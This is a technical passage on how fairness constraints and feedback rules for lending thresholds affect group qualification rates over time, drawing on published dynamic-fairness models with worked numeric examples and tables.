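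Using a different model, *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) reports that randomness alone can drive two groups with equal advantages apart, although the separation later dissipates and the groups are equal on average in the long run. If one group has even a very small "affinity advantage", a type of network effect, the separation can persist. The paper concludes that reaching demographic parity once is not enough, because unfairness can reappear. A bank whose applicants imitate one another therefore has reason to keep measuring the gap after it closes.

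### Changing the threshold for everybody

Raab and Liu prove that a bank does not durably remove the gap by being stricter or more lenient with everybody for a few years. The rigid-pole argument applies to any common threshold, not just the most profitable one, so the odds ratio stays the same under any sequence of common thresholds. When the bank goes back to its usual rule, the average returns to 42.9%, and the groups return to exactly the rates they had before.

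In the meantime, the policy can look like a success. Suppose the communities' qualification rates are 55.8% and 30%, and the bank holds its threshold at 0.5 for five years, accepting 69% of qualified and 7% of unqualified applicants, then returns to the group-blind rule.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55.8% | 30.0% | 25.8 points |
| After five years of strictness | 96.3% | 89.9% | 6.4 points |
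| One year after the return | 87.7% | 70.8% | 16.9 points |
| Two years after | 75.0% | 50.5% | 24.6 points |
| Five years after | 57.7% | 31.6% | 26.1 points |
| In the long run | 55.8% | 30.0% | 25.8 points |

After five years, the gap is three quarters smaller, but only because both rates are close to 100%. The odds ratio is still 2.95. The profitable threshold for a population that is 93% qualified is so low that the bank now accepts about two thirds of unqualified applicants. Being unqualified is advantageous again, and most of the gap returns within two years.

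Leniency narrows the gap in a worse way, by leaving hardly anyone in either community qualified. If the bank holds its threshold at −0.5 for five years, the qualification rate falls to 5.8% in A and 2.1% in B, a gap of less than 4 points. This extreme levelling down also reverses when the bank returns to its usual rule.

A permanent shift in the threshold does have a lasting effect, mainly on the overall qualification rate. Suppose the bank always sets its threshold 0.5 above the most profitable level. The two behaviours are still equally successful only when the threshold is 0.031, so the overall rate rises until the most profitable threshold is 0.5 below that, which happens at about 67%. A then settles at 78.7% and B at 55.6%. Both communities are much better qualified than before, but the gap is still 23 points and the bank earns somewhat less.

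## Predicting what a fixed fairness constraint will do

In the imitation model, no common threshold can permanently close the gap between two communities' qualification rates. Many fairness constraints make the bank set a separate threshold for each community, which can change one community's rate relative to the other's. Whether this narrows or widens the gap depends on which community faces the stricter threshold and on how its members respond.

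### How a constraint sets the thresholds

Zhang and colleagues prove that a bank constrained by demographic parity or equality of opportunity still maximises its immediate gain by setting one score threshold per group, as long as a higher score always means a higher chance of being qualified. Without a constraint, an applicant at each group's threshold has the bank's break-even chance of being qualified, which is 44.4% in the main imitation example.

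Under demographic parity, the two thresholds must instead satisfy

p_A · γ_A + p_B · γ_B = break-even chance

where p is a group's share of the population and γ is the chance that an applicant exactly at the group's threshold is qualified. To see why, suppose the bank loosens both thresholds just enough to accept another 1% of each group. Acceptance rates stay equal, and the extra borrowers come from the two groups in proportion to their size. Their average chance of being qualified is the left-hand side of the equation. If it is above the break-even chance, the bank gains by loosening further, and if it is below, the bank gains by tightening.

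Equality of opportunity requires the bank to add the same percentage of each group's qualified people. It has to accept about 1/γ borderline applicants to reach one who is qualified, so the condition becomes

p_A · s_A / γ_A + p_B · s_B / γ_B = (p_A · s_A + p_B · s_B) / break-even chance

The table applies these rules to two communities of equal size with qualification rates of 60% and 30%, using the bell-curve scores and the costs from the imitation example.

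| Rule | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Chance qualified at A's threshold | Chance qualified at B's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific optimum | −0.31 | 0.31 | 44% | 44% |
| Equality of opportunity | −0.01 | −0.01 | 59% | 30% |
| Demographic parity | 0.33 | −0.46 | 74% | 14% |

As in the first lending example, equality of opportunity leads to a single threshold, the same one a group-blind bank would choose. A bank that already uses one threshold for everybody would therefore change nothing by adopting this constraint. Zhang and colleagues compare constraints with the group-specific optimum. Compared with that optimum, both equality of opportunity and demographic parity make the bank stricter in A and more lenient in B, and demographic parity makes the larger change in each group.

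Group size determines which threshold moves more. If A made up 90% of the population, demographic parity would put the thresholds at −0.23 for A and −0.93 for B. The bank would barely change its treatment of A, because turning away profitable borrowers from such a large group is expensive. In B it would accept applicants with as little as a 6% chance of being qualified.

### Why the same constraint can narrow or widen a gap

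Zhang and colleagues' theorems on constraints use the transition model and assume that the system has only one equilibrium.

Suppose the groups have the same score distributions but different transition probabilities. If the leg-up effect dominates in both groups, demographic parity and equality of opportunity leave a gap no larger than the one under the group-specific optimum. If the lack-of-motivation effect dominates, they leave a gap at least as large. As the table shows, both constraints are stricter with A and more lenient with B than the group-specific optimum is. This lowers A's qualification rate and raises B's when acceptance helps people qualify, and does the reverse when acceptance makes them complacent.

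The theorem does not guarantee equality, because the group that was behind stays behind or at best catches up. In nine leg-up examples with randomly generated transition probabilities, demographic parity reduced the lasting gap by 2% to 41%. The largest reduction was from 61 points to 36. In nine lack-of-motivation examples, it widened the gap by 10% to 52%, in one case from 18 points to 28. In every example, equality of opportunity changed the gap in the same direction as demographic parity, but by less.

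Zhang and colleagues show that a bank can also keep the constraint and raise both groups' long-run qualification rates by giving up some immediate profit. It would set looser thresholds than the most profitable fair ones in the leg-up case, and stricter ones in the lack-of-motivation case. In either case, support that increases any of a group's transition probabilities also raises that group's long-run rate.

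Constraints have different effects when the groups respond identically but their scores differ. Zhang and colleagues consider a test on which qualified people score alike in both groups, while B's unqualified people tend to score lower than A's. The test is therefore better at detecting unqualified people in B. When acceptance helps people become qualified, B ends up with a lower qualification rate than A, because fewer of its unqualified members get the loan that might have helped them. If a qualified borrower is valuable enough to the bank, equality of opportunity always narrows this gap but cannot put B ahead. Demographic parity either narrows it or reverses it. In one example the gap was 26 points without a constraint, 17 under equality of opportunity and 0.2 under demographic parity. Where parity put B ahead in these examples, the lead was under a tenth of a point.

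Constraints can also disturb an equality that would have arisen without them. Suppose two groups with different score distributions settle at the same qualification rate under the group-specific optimum. Their acceptance rates will usually differ because their score distributions do. To equalise the acceptance rates, the bank has to move its thresholds, and the qualification rates then diverge. Zhang and colleagues prove that both constraints break the equality when the score distributions differ and preserve it when they are the same.

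### The credit-score simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested both constraints in their lending simulation, which starts from US credit scores compiled by the Federal Reserve. The population was 12% African American and 88% Caucasian. For each group, they fitted one score distribution to the people who repaid and another to those who did not. They then calculated the bank's thresholds, updated the repayment rates with assumed transition probabilities, and repeated the process until the rates settled.

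In the first set of runs, both groups had the same transition probabilities. An unqualified person whom the bank rejected had a 10% chance of qualifying by the next round, and a qualified person whom it accepted had a 90% chance of staying qualified. The other two probabilities, T01 (unqualified and accepted) and T10 (qualified and rejected), each took five values between 0.1 and 0.9.

Demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates across these settings. Equality of opportunity did so only when T10 was large enough, meaning that qualified people were likely enough to stay qualified after a rejection. When T10 was small, inequality under this constraint grew as T01 rose. In a second set of runs, the researchers gave African American borrowers lower transition probabilities overall, and the gap widened further.

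All the runs assumed that being accepted helps people qualify later. The researchers based this assumption on studies of group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. The success of demographic parity in this simulation therefore doesn't show whether it would work in lending where easy approval weakens the incentive to qualify.

### When more lenient standards backfire

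Loans may help only some of the people who get them. In the one-round lending model of Liu and colleagues, suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then helps, on average, anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only to people whose chance is above 83%, so it refuses applicants between these two figures who would benefit from a loan.

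If the bank loosens a group's threshold, the group's average score therefore improves at first. The improvement is largest when the threshold reaches applicants with a two-thirds chance of repaying. Beyond that point, each extra loan does harm on average, and eventually the group is worse off than if none of its members had borrowed. Liu and colleagues call the graph of this relationship the outcome curve. They prove that an unconstrained bank never lowers a group's average score if it is more cautious than the borrowers' own interests require.

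A constraint can push the bank past the peak. The risk is greatest for a small group, because the bank then matches the large group's acceptance rate almost regardless of who is left to accept, as in the 90% example above. Equality of opportunity can also push the bank past the peak, although it sometimes helps a group that demographic parity would harm. Equality of opportunity can even give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than no constraint would, when that group's qualified members are already more likely to get a loan than the other group's. Large differences within the disadvantaged group can cause this.

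Liu and colleagues found no general ranking of the two criteria. Both look better if the bank has been underestimating a group's scores, because it then starts with too few loans and can lend more before it does harm. Liu and colleagues also suggest maximising the group's average score directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. This requires a reliable forecast of how loans affect scores, but so does any claim that a constraint helps the group.

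In Coate and Loury's model of the labour market, a lenient standard can backfire by removing workers' reason to qualify. In the earlier example of a test with three possible results, 72% of the group facing the lenient standard invest in qualifying, compared with 63% of the group facing the strict one. Employers give the better job to 77.6% of the first group and 44.1% of the second.

Suppose that the law requires equal rates and that the second group makes up 5% of the workforce. Employers would lose more by turning away good workers from the large group than by accepting bad ones from the small group, so they raise the small group's rate to 77.6%. Only 70.4% of that group passed or had an unclear result, so employers have to accept some who failed. Qualifying is now worth less, because a worker may get the job without it. The share who invest falls to 54%, and employers have to accept even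 more workers who failed. In the following rounds, the share falls to 44%, then 36%, and settles at 28%, which widens the gap between the groups from 9 points to 44. By then, employers accept about 61% of the small group's failing workers.

Coate and Loury call this kind of outcome a patronizing equilibrium. Employers correctly believe that fewer of the group's members are qualified, and the low standard they use to meet the requirement keeps it that way. If the groups also differ in how hard it is to qualify, parity can widen the gap further. Coate and Loury argue that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

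They also prove that a patronizing equilibrium is impossible if a stricter standard always lowers the acceptance rate. A stricter standard excludes more people, but up to a point it also leads more people to qualify, so the first effect must always outweigh the second. Employers can then satisfy parity only by using the same standard for both groups, and the government could withdraw the requirement without the gap returning. Roughly speaking, this happens if the test reveals little about who has qualified, or if qualifying isn't worthwhile for the average worker even under the strongest incentives. Even then, the groups may become equal at a level that leaves both worse off than before.

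### When parity breaks a vicious circle

Demographic parity looks much better in models where acceptance itself builds up a group's qualifications. Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, describe an institution with a fixed number of places that always picks the people who will succeed. It makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds. Each group's average score decays over time and rises with the group's acceptance rate:

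next average = (1 − α) · average + β · acceptance rate

In one example, a protected group of 100 people and a larger group of 200 compete for 50 places, with α = 0.5 and β = 5. If the protected group starts even slightly behind, it gets fewer places per person, falls further behind and ends with no places. Its average score sinks to zero, while the larger group's settles at 2.5. Under demographic parity, both averages settle at 1.67. The best applicants from each group are then also the best applicants overall, so parity no longer reduces the accuracy of the institution's choices.

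The average over all 300 people is 1.67 either way, because the number of places is fixed and each adds the same amount. Parity spreads the total gain equally, which helps the protected group and lowers the larger group's average. The model includes nothing like a default or a weakened incentive, and Paaßen and colleagues use it to show that context matters, not as a realistic account of every setting.

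Mouzannar and colleagues reach a more mixed conclusion with their general response functions. Their institution can see who is qualified, and it can satisfy demographic parity in two ways. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. The institution can accept all of B's qualified people and only half of A's, accepting 30% of each group. Or it can accept all the qualified people in both groups and 43% of B's unqualified people, accepting 60% of each group. If the groups are the same size, it under-accepts in A when it loses more by accepting an unqualified person than it gains by accepting a qualified one, and over-accepts in B when the reverse is true.

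Under-acceptance reliably closes the gap. The share of people who are both qualified and accepted is 30% in each group, and nobody unqualified gets in. Because the response functions depend only on these shares, they take the same values, f1 and f0, in both groups, and

next gap = (f1 − f0) · current gap

Mouzannar and colleagues assume that staying qualified is at least as likely as becoming qualified, so the gap in qualification rates shrinks without changing sign. But the constraint doesn't change how B's members are treated or the path their qualification rate follows. The gap closes because A's rate moves to B's, which is complete levelling down if B was stuck at a low rate.

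With over-acceptance, A follows its unconstrained path and B's rate changes. If the groups become equal, they do so at A's level, and the institution's long-run gain is at least as high as without the constraint. But they may not become equal, and over-acceptance can even prevent an equality that would have arisen without it. In other cases it speeds up convergence enough for the institution to earn more over time.

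### Penalties with an adjustable weight

A regulator may fine unequal acceptance rates instead of forbidding them. The institution then maximises its gain minus λ · g(Δ), where Δ is the difference in acceptance rates, g turns the difference into a fine, and λ is the weight of the fine. At λ = 0 the institution ignores fairness, and as λ grows its decisions approach those under the full constraint.

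In *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, Montaseri and Gohari (2024) find that the effect of a fine depends on how it grows with Δ. They sort people into a finite number of qualification levels and assume that none exactly breaks even, so any departure from the most profitable decisions has a minimum cost. A fine proportional to Δ has no effect until it exceeds that cost, but a large enough one achieves full parity. A fine proportional to Δ² never achieves full parity, because it becomes negligible as Δ approaches zero.

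Montaseri and Gohari then let qualifications respond to decisions, with the same transition probabilities in both groups. They prove that if every transition is possible and there is no fine, the difference in acceptance rates disappears in the long run, but a fine can prevent this. In their example, people are worth −2, −1 or +2 to the institution, and acceptance makes those at the middle level more likely to drop to the lowest. Initially, 60% of one group and 40% of the other are at the top level. With a proportional fine and a weight below 0.5, the fine doesn't change decisions and the difference fades. With a weight above 1, acceptance rates are equal from the start. Between 0.5 and 1, the fine makes the difference grow and then persist, whereas it would disappear without a fine.

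To find out how common such cases are, they started from the grades of about 20,000 US law students and randomly generated 20 sets of transition probabilities. Under a moderate fine, the difference in acceptance rates ended up larger than it began in 7 of the 20. That share depends on how they drew the probabilities, so it is weak evidence of how often real fines would fail. They also simulated 100 cases in which qualifications change one level at a time and acceptance improves people's prospects, and the groups converged in all of them. As in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the fine was safest where acceptance helped the people accepted.

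In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when penalising unfairness more heavily would leave both the lender and the disadvantaged group better off after one round of responses. Their lender sets thresholds by minimising (1 − λ) · loss + λ · unfairness on existing data. It then applies the same thresholds to people whose scores have changed as a result of its first decisions.

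Accepting an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan to them is safer. If they default, the lender can reject them next time. A lender that counts only the profits and losses on loans it makes therefore gains from slightly more lenient thresholds whenever repayment improves a borrower's later prospects. For any weight λ below a certain value, some larger weight then reduces loss, unfairness or both without increasing either.

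This result holds if unfairness means the rejection rate of the worse-off group, because reducing that rate never requires the lender to be stricter with anyone. If unfairness means the difference between the groups' rejection rates, the lender also raises the advantaged group's threshold. The result then holds only if the gain on one group outweighs the loss on the other and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged group after deployment.

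Valdrighi and colleagues illustrated both cases with the Federal Reserve's credit scores and 500,000 simulated applicants. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Defaulting lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and being rejected lowered it by 50.

| Points gained by repaying | Weights below this were worse for both sides | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
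|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With a weight of zero, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for white applicants was the same in all three cases. When the researchers used the difference in rejection rates instead, with 75 points for repayment, the threshold for white applicants rose from around 600 to 700. White applicants were 88% of the population. The lender's later loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

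In these results, the disadvantaged group is better served in that the lender rejects fewer of its members, but their ability to repay may still fall. When repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, the extra loans raise scores on average only if the new borrowers' chance of repaying is above two thirds, as in the outcome curve.

A lender that judges itself by accuracy can miss such a decline. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whatever it decides. If the applicant gets a loan, defaults and drops to a 30% chance of repaying, the lender can reject them next time and be wrong only 30% of the time. Its accuracy has improved because the borrower is worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which scores could only fall. As the weight on fairness rose, the lender's accuracy improved while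 the average qualification of Black applicants declined. A lender that counted profits and losses saw no such improvement.

### Checking a constraint before using it

These results suggest a test that a bank can apply to any proposed constraint. It should find each group's response direction first, and then calculate which way the constraint would move that group's threshold from where it is now. If A is the group ahead, the effects compared with making no change are:

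| Effect of the constraint on thresholds | Strictness lowers later qualification | Strictness raises later qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter in A, looser in B | A falls, B rises, gap narrows | A rises, B falls, gap widens |
| Stricter in A only | A falls, gap narrows by levelling down | A rises, gap widens |
| Looser in B only | B rises, gap narrows | B falls, gap widens |

For a bank that applies one threshold to both groups, with the score distributions in the first table of this section, equality of opportunity changes neither group's threshold, so the gap develops as it would have without the constraint. Demographic parity makes the bank stricter with group A and more lenient with group B. This should narrow the gap if loans help people become creditworthy, but widen it under the payoffs in Raab and Liu's main simulation, where strictness encourages people to qualify.

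The direction of the response can differ between groups, and it can reverse as a threshold moves. Lending to a few more people may help a group even though lending to many more would harm it. The bank therefore has to check the response at the thresholds the constraint would set as well as at its current ones.

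## Deriving a feedback rule for the thresholds

With Raab and Liu's feedback rule, the bank starts from the change in qualification rates it wants and uses the imitation model to work out which thresholds would produce it. With a fixed constraint, the bank finds out whether its thresholds narrow or widen the qualification gap only after setting them.

### From thresholds to qualification rates

In the main setting, two communities of equal size with qualification rates of 55.8% and 30% are at equilibrium under a common threshold of 0.031. Qualified and unqualified people are equally successful there (W1 = W0 = 0.917), so neither rate changes.

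If the bank raises one community's threshold by a small amount δ, both kinds of people lose some loans, and W1/W0 changes from 1 to about 1 + κδ, where

κ = [(U01 − U00) · q₀(φ) − (U11 − U10) · q₁(φ)] / W1

The first term in the brackets is the success that unqualified people lose per unit of extra strictness, and the second is what qualified people lose. In the main setting, κ is (5.4 × 0.234 − 0.5 × 0.249) / 0.917, or about 1.24. Raising the threshold by 0.01 therefore multiplies the community's odds of being qualified by about 1.0124. For small changes, the effect on the qualification rate itself is

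change in s ≈ κ · s(1 − s) · δ

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when half of a community is qualified but only 0.0475 when 5% is, so imitation changes a community slowly when nearly everyone already behaves the same way.

The bank wants B's rate to rise and A's to fall, each in proportion to the gap. It also wants the overall rate to stay where it is, because a change in that rate would alter its most profitable threshold and set off the recovery process that returns the average to 42.9%. The overall rate stays put if p_A times A's change and p_B times B's change add up to zero, where p is a group's share of the population. The bank can achieve this by making B's change proportional to p_A and A's to −p_B. Dividing each desired change by s(1 − s) then gives the thresholds:

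φ_B = φ + ε · p_A · (s_A − s_B) / [s_B(1 − s_B)]

φ_A = φ − ε · p_B · (s_A − s_B) / [s_A(1 − s_A)]

Here φ is the ordinary group-blind threshold, which the bank recalculates every round, and ε is the gain. Putting these shifts into the previous equation cancels the s(1 − s) terms. B's rate rises by κε · p_A times the gap, and A's falls by κε · p_B times the gap. Weighted by group size, the two changes cancel, and because p_A + p_B = 1,

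next gap ≈ (1 − κε) · current gap

Because of the size weights, the smaller group's rate changes more than the larger group's. A one-point shift in the larger group's rate affects more people, so the smaller group's rate has to move further to balance it. If A made up 90% of the population, B's rise would account for nine tenths of the narrowing.

The same reasoning covers any number of groups. Each group's threshold becomes

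φ_g = φ + ε · (s̄ − s_g) / [s_g(1 − s_g)]

where s̄ is again the overall qualification rate. With two groups, s̄ − s_B equals p_A(s_A − s_B), which gives back the earlier formula. A group exactly at the average keeps the ordinary threshold, and every other group's distance from the average shrinks by the same proportion.

To use the rule, the bank has to measure the qualification rates and know the group sizes, but it does not need the exact value of κ. If κ were half as large as expected, the gap would close about half as fast, whereas a schedule of thresholds fixed in advance from that overestimate would leave part of the gap open. The bank does need to know the sign of κ, because with the wrong sign the gap grows.

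### One round in numbers

With a gain of 0.1, the 25.8-point gap between the communities raises B's threshold by

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.258 / (0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.061

and lowers A's by

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.258 / (0.558 × 0.442) ≈ 0.052

B's threshold becomes 0.092 and A's becomes −0.021. In B, W1 falls slightly to 0.909, while W0 falls to 0.842. The odds rise by 8%, which raises the qualification rate from 30% to 31.6%. In A, W1 rises to 0.923 and W0 to 0.985, and the rate falls to 54.2%. The gap is now 22.6 points, and the overall rate is still 42.9%.

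The approximate formula gives almost the same answer, since 1 − κε is about 0.876. At that pace the gap halves in a little over five rounds. The table shows the full calculation over a longer period, in which the bank measures both rates and resets its thresholds each year.

| Years of feedback | A | B | Gap | Next shift in A's threshold | Next shift in B's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.8% | 30.0% | 25.8 points | −0.052 | +0.061 |
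| 1 | 54.2% | 31.6% | 22.6 points | −0.045 | +0.052 |
| 5 | 49.5% | 36.3% | 13.2 points | −0.026 | +0.029 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 39.5% | 6.8 points | −0.014 | +0.014 |
| 20 | 43.8% | 42.0% | 1.8 points | −0.004 | +0.004 |

Each year's shift is measured from the ordinary threshold, so the shifts do not add up. As the gap closes, the shifts shrink and both communities return to the same threshold. If the bank went back to a group-blind rule after 20 years, the remaining gap of about two points would persist but not grow by itself.

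In practice, chance events would keep reopening the gap, as *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* warns. In the earlier example of random shocks, a gap of around 17 points was not unusual after 25 years. With the feedback rule at a gain of 0.1, the typical gap would level off at about 7 points. The bank would therefore have to leave the rule on, even though it would do little in most years.

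A larger gain closes the gap faster, but the derivation assumes small shifts. When a group's rate is close to zero, the rule divides by a very small number and the shift becomes large. Suppose A is at 84.8% and B is at 1%, which is also an equilibrium in the main setting. Even with a gain of 0.1, the formula raises B's threshold by 4.2, and the bank would lend to fewer than one in 1,000 of B's qualified applicants. A bank with groups this unequal would need to cap the shift or use a much smaller gain.

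### Who faces the stricter threshold

In the main setting, the rule is stricter for B, the community with fewer qualified people. Someone from B with a score of 0.05 would be refused a loan that someone from A with the same score would get.

This happens because, under these payoffs, a loan adds far more to an unqualified person's success (5.4) than to a qualified person's (0.5). When the bank tightens B's threshold, average success therefore falls much less among qualified people than among unqualified people, so more people copy their qualified neighbours.

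This does not depend on the exact numbers, because κ is positive at every stable group-blind equilibrium between the extremes. Near any such equilibrium, a feedback rule that closes the gap must therefore be stricter with the less qualified group.

The rule may immediately harm people who are already qualified. Out of 1,000 applicants from B, the first round turns away about 15 whom the bank would otherwise have accepted, and about 5 of them would have repaid. In A, the bank accepts about 13 more people per 1,000, of whom about 7 would repay. The benefit to B comes later and goes to those who become qualified because of what they see around them. Whether this tradeoff is lawful or fair is a separate question, but a bank could not honestly describe the rule as giving B easier access to loans.

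A profit-maximising bank that could set separate thresholds would shift them in the same direction but further, to −0.23 in A and 0.31 in B. At a gain of 0.1, the feedback rule makes only a small part of that shift. The rule differs from the group-specific optimum in its purpose and in the source of its shifts, but the two might look the same to a refused applicant from B.

### When the gain has to be negative

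The direction reverses when a stricter threshold discourages people from qualifying. This happens in the third of Raab and Liu's settings, where, as described earlier, a loan adds to the success of qualified people only. A stricter threshold then makes qualifying less rewarding, so the gain κ is negative. For 1 − κε to be below 1, ε must be negative too, which gives the less qualified community the looser threshold.

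The next table shows the results of applying both signs to the same two communities, with the scores and costs from the main setting but these payoffs. It gives the ratio of the communities' odds as well as their rates, because both rates rise steeply towards 100% whatever the bank does, so the gap in percentage points would eventually shrink even under a single threshold.

| | A after one round | B after one round | Ratio of odds |
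|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 76.2% | 52.1% | 2.95 |
| Gain of +0.1 | 76.4% | 51.6% | 3.04 |
| Gain of −0.1 | 75.9% | 52.5% | 2.86 |

The ratio starts at 2.95 and stays there with one threshold. The gain that worked in the main setting moves the communities further apart, while the negative gain moves them closer together.

This example also falls outside the conditions of Raab and Liu's theorem, because its only equilibrium between the extremes is unstable. The feedback rule can still reduce inequality as the rates rise toward 100%, but the rates do not stay near a fixed average, and the prediction that the overall rate stays constant no longer applies.

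The bank cannot determine the sign of the correction from the size of the gap or from its profits. Two banks with the same qualification rates, scores and costs could need opposite corrections because their applicants respond differently.

### Levelling down

In the main setting, both communities end at 42.9%. B gains 12.9 points and A loses 12.9, so half of the narrowing is levelling down. This follows from keeping the overall rate constant. With groups of unequal size, the share of the narrowing that comes from A's decline equals B's share of the population. If B made up 90% of the population, 90% of the narrowing would come from A becoming less qualified.

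At first, group A's members receive more loans because the bank lowers their threshold. But easier approval weakens their reason to qualify, so A has 16 fewer qualified people per 1,000 in the first round.

Whether this counts against the rule depends on the bank's goal. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish "egalitarian" fairness, which reduces the difference between two groups' losses, from "Rawlsian" fairness, which reduces the loss of whichever group is worse off. Raab and Liu's target is egalitarian, because it is met equally well whether both groups are at 30% or both are at 55.8%.

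A bank that cared only about raising B's rate might tighten B's threshold and leave A's at the ordinary level. After one round, B's rate would be 31.6%, A's would still be 55.8%, and the overall rate would have risen to 43.7%. But with more qualified applicants overall, the most profitable common threshold falls, and A's members then have less reason to qualify. As long as the bank keeps returning to that threshold and its correction to B's threshold shrinks with the gap, A's decline is only delayed, and both communities still end at 42.9%.

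To avoid the decline, the bank has to give up some profit permanently. It could run the feedback rule and also keep everybody's threshold 0.26 above the most profitable level. The two communities would then settle at 55.8%, A's original rate. By then, the common threshold would be back at its original level of 0.031. The bank would give up the profit it could make by loosening the threshold as more people qualified. In the first two rounds, both communities would face stricter thresholds than before, and A's rate would climb to about 64%. From the third round on, A's threshold would be below its original level, and A's rate would gradually fall back to 55.8%. B's threshold would stay above its original level until the gap closed.

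### Adding leniency for everybody

Raab and Liu remark that the bank could also loosen the thresholds equally for every group, so that the rule rejects nobody who would have received a loan without it. Within a single round, this answers the complaint that the rule takes loans away from the less qualified community, but it changes who benefits and how the gap closes.

In the first round, the bank would have to lower both thresholds by 0.061 to cancel the increase in B's threshold. B's threshold returns to 0.031, while A's falls to −0.083. The distance between the two thresholds is the same as before, but all the leniency now goes to A, the better-qualified community. B's rate stays at 30%, since 0.031 is the threshold at which its members have no reason to change. A's rate falls to 52.3%. The gap narrows slightly more than under the original rule, to 22.3 points, but only because A's rate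 falls, and the overall rate drops from 42.9% to 41.2%.

The outcome depends on whom the promise covers. If the bank promises to accept everyone whom a group-blind bank would accept that year, B always faces the current group-blind threshold. As the overall rate falls, that threshold rises to 0.067 in the second year and 0.077 in the third, and B's qualification rate starts to grow. The overall rate falls to a minimum of about 40.7% and eventually returns to 42.9%. But from the second year on, the bank rejects some B applicants whom it would have accepted before the programme began.

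The bank might instead promise never to raise B's threshold above its original level. It then cannot make qualification more attractive in B, so B's qualification rate stays at 30% indefinitely. The gap can close only if A's rate falls to 30%.

| | A after five years | B after five years | Overall after five years | Both in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feedback rule | 49.5% | 36.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
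| B always faces the current group-blind threshold | 47.7% | 34.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
| B's threshold never exceeds 0.031 | 42.6% | 30.0% | 36.3% | 30.0% |

After five years the gap is about 13 points in all three cases. A bank that reported only the gap would not reveal that, in the last case, nobody in B had become better qualified.

The remark is more useful where strictness discourages qualification. In that case, the negative gain loosens B's threshold and tightens A's, so cancelling the increase in A's threshold puts the whole adjustment into loosening B's. With the payoffs of the third setting, B's rate would reach 52.8% after one round instead of 52.1%, and A's would be the same as under one threshold. The gap would narrow without levelling down, and nobody would lose a loan in that round.

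### Correcting a decision and correcting a population

Similar feedback rules are common in ranking systems, where the control problem is easier. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news site whose readers are 51% right-leaning and 49% left-leaning. If each reader wants only articles from their own side, ranking ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning articles by average relevance puts all the right-leaning ones at the top. A difference of two percentage points in relevance then produces a much larger difference in exposure, the chance that a reader looks at an article.

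Their controller, FairCo, keeps a running total of each group's exposure relative to its merit, which they define as average relevance. It then sorts articles by

estimated relevance + λ · error

where the error measures how far an article's group has fallen behind the best-served group. The number λ plays the role of the gain. A group that has received too little exposure moves up the ranking until it catches up. In simulations with 30 articles and up to 3,000 readers, FairCo greatly reduced unfairness at a small cost in ranking quality. It did so even when the first readers all came from one side, which gave that side's articles a head start.

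Morik and colleagues prove that, for any positive λ, the average disparity in exposure shrinks to zero in proportion to one over the number of readers. The proof assumes that the merit estimates have settled and that ranking a group higher gives it at least as much exposure for its merit as the group below. A high λ can make the ranking oscillate, and a low one slows convergence, but neither reverses the direction of the correction.

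The guarantee is so broad because the platform controls exposure directly, by moving articles up or down the page. In the model, readers arrive independently from a fixed population, so an article's relevance does not depend on its past exposure. The bank's thresholds, by contrast, affect qualification rates only through people's reactions, which can raise or lower those rates.

*FARE* (2026) uses proportional control to divide exposure among items of financial content. It offers no guarantee of convergence, because adjustments affect the ranking nonlinearly and the gain grows as the deadline for meeting the target approaches. Some error remains in certain settings, and the controller diverges when a second objective has a heavy weight.

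Lenders could apply the same approach to acceptance rates. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes a controller that tracks the running difference between two groups' acceptance rates. When one group falls behind the target, the controller favours accepting that group's next applicant or rejecting the other group's. It reverses a decision that does neither with a probability that depends on the current difference.

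If a bank in the main setting used this controller to equalise acceptance rates, the controller would work against Raab and Liu's rule. Under the common threshold, the bank accepts 53% of A's applicants and 36% of B's. The controller would accept more people from B and fewer from A, which in this setting lowers B's qualification rate and raises A's. It could keep acceptance rates equal every day while the qualification gap widened.

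Exposure is no longer a simple target once it affects what people do later. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with a platform that has 210 users, 10 of whom belong to a group with unusual tastes. If the platform shows everyone the creator they like best, the creator who serves this small group gets less than 5% of the exposure, and creators in the example tend to leave when their share is below 10%. Once this creator leaves, the value of the small group's best recommendation drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

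Guaranteeing every creator a minimum share of exposure would keep this creator on the platform, but it would also promote a third creator whom no group prefers. Basing the guarantee on relevance avoids that. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore use a fast controller to adjust individual rankings to meet exposure targets, and a slower process to choose those targets based on how users and creators are expected to respond over months. Raab and Liu's rule belongs to the slower kind, since the effect of a threshold appears only after people have had time to react to it.

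## Comparing feedback with fixed constraints on one population

The feedback rule closes the gap in the main setting, but other rules might also close it, perhaps faster or at a lower cost. A fair comparison changes only the bank's rule and keeps the population the same. Here, communities A and B are equally large and start with qualification rates of 55.8% and 30%. People respond by imitation, with the scores, costs and payoffs of the main setting.

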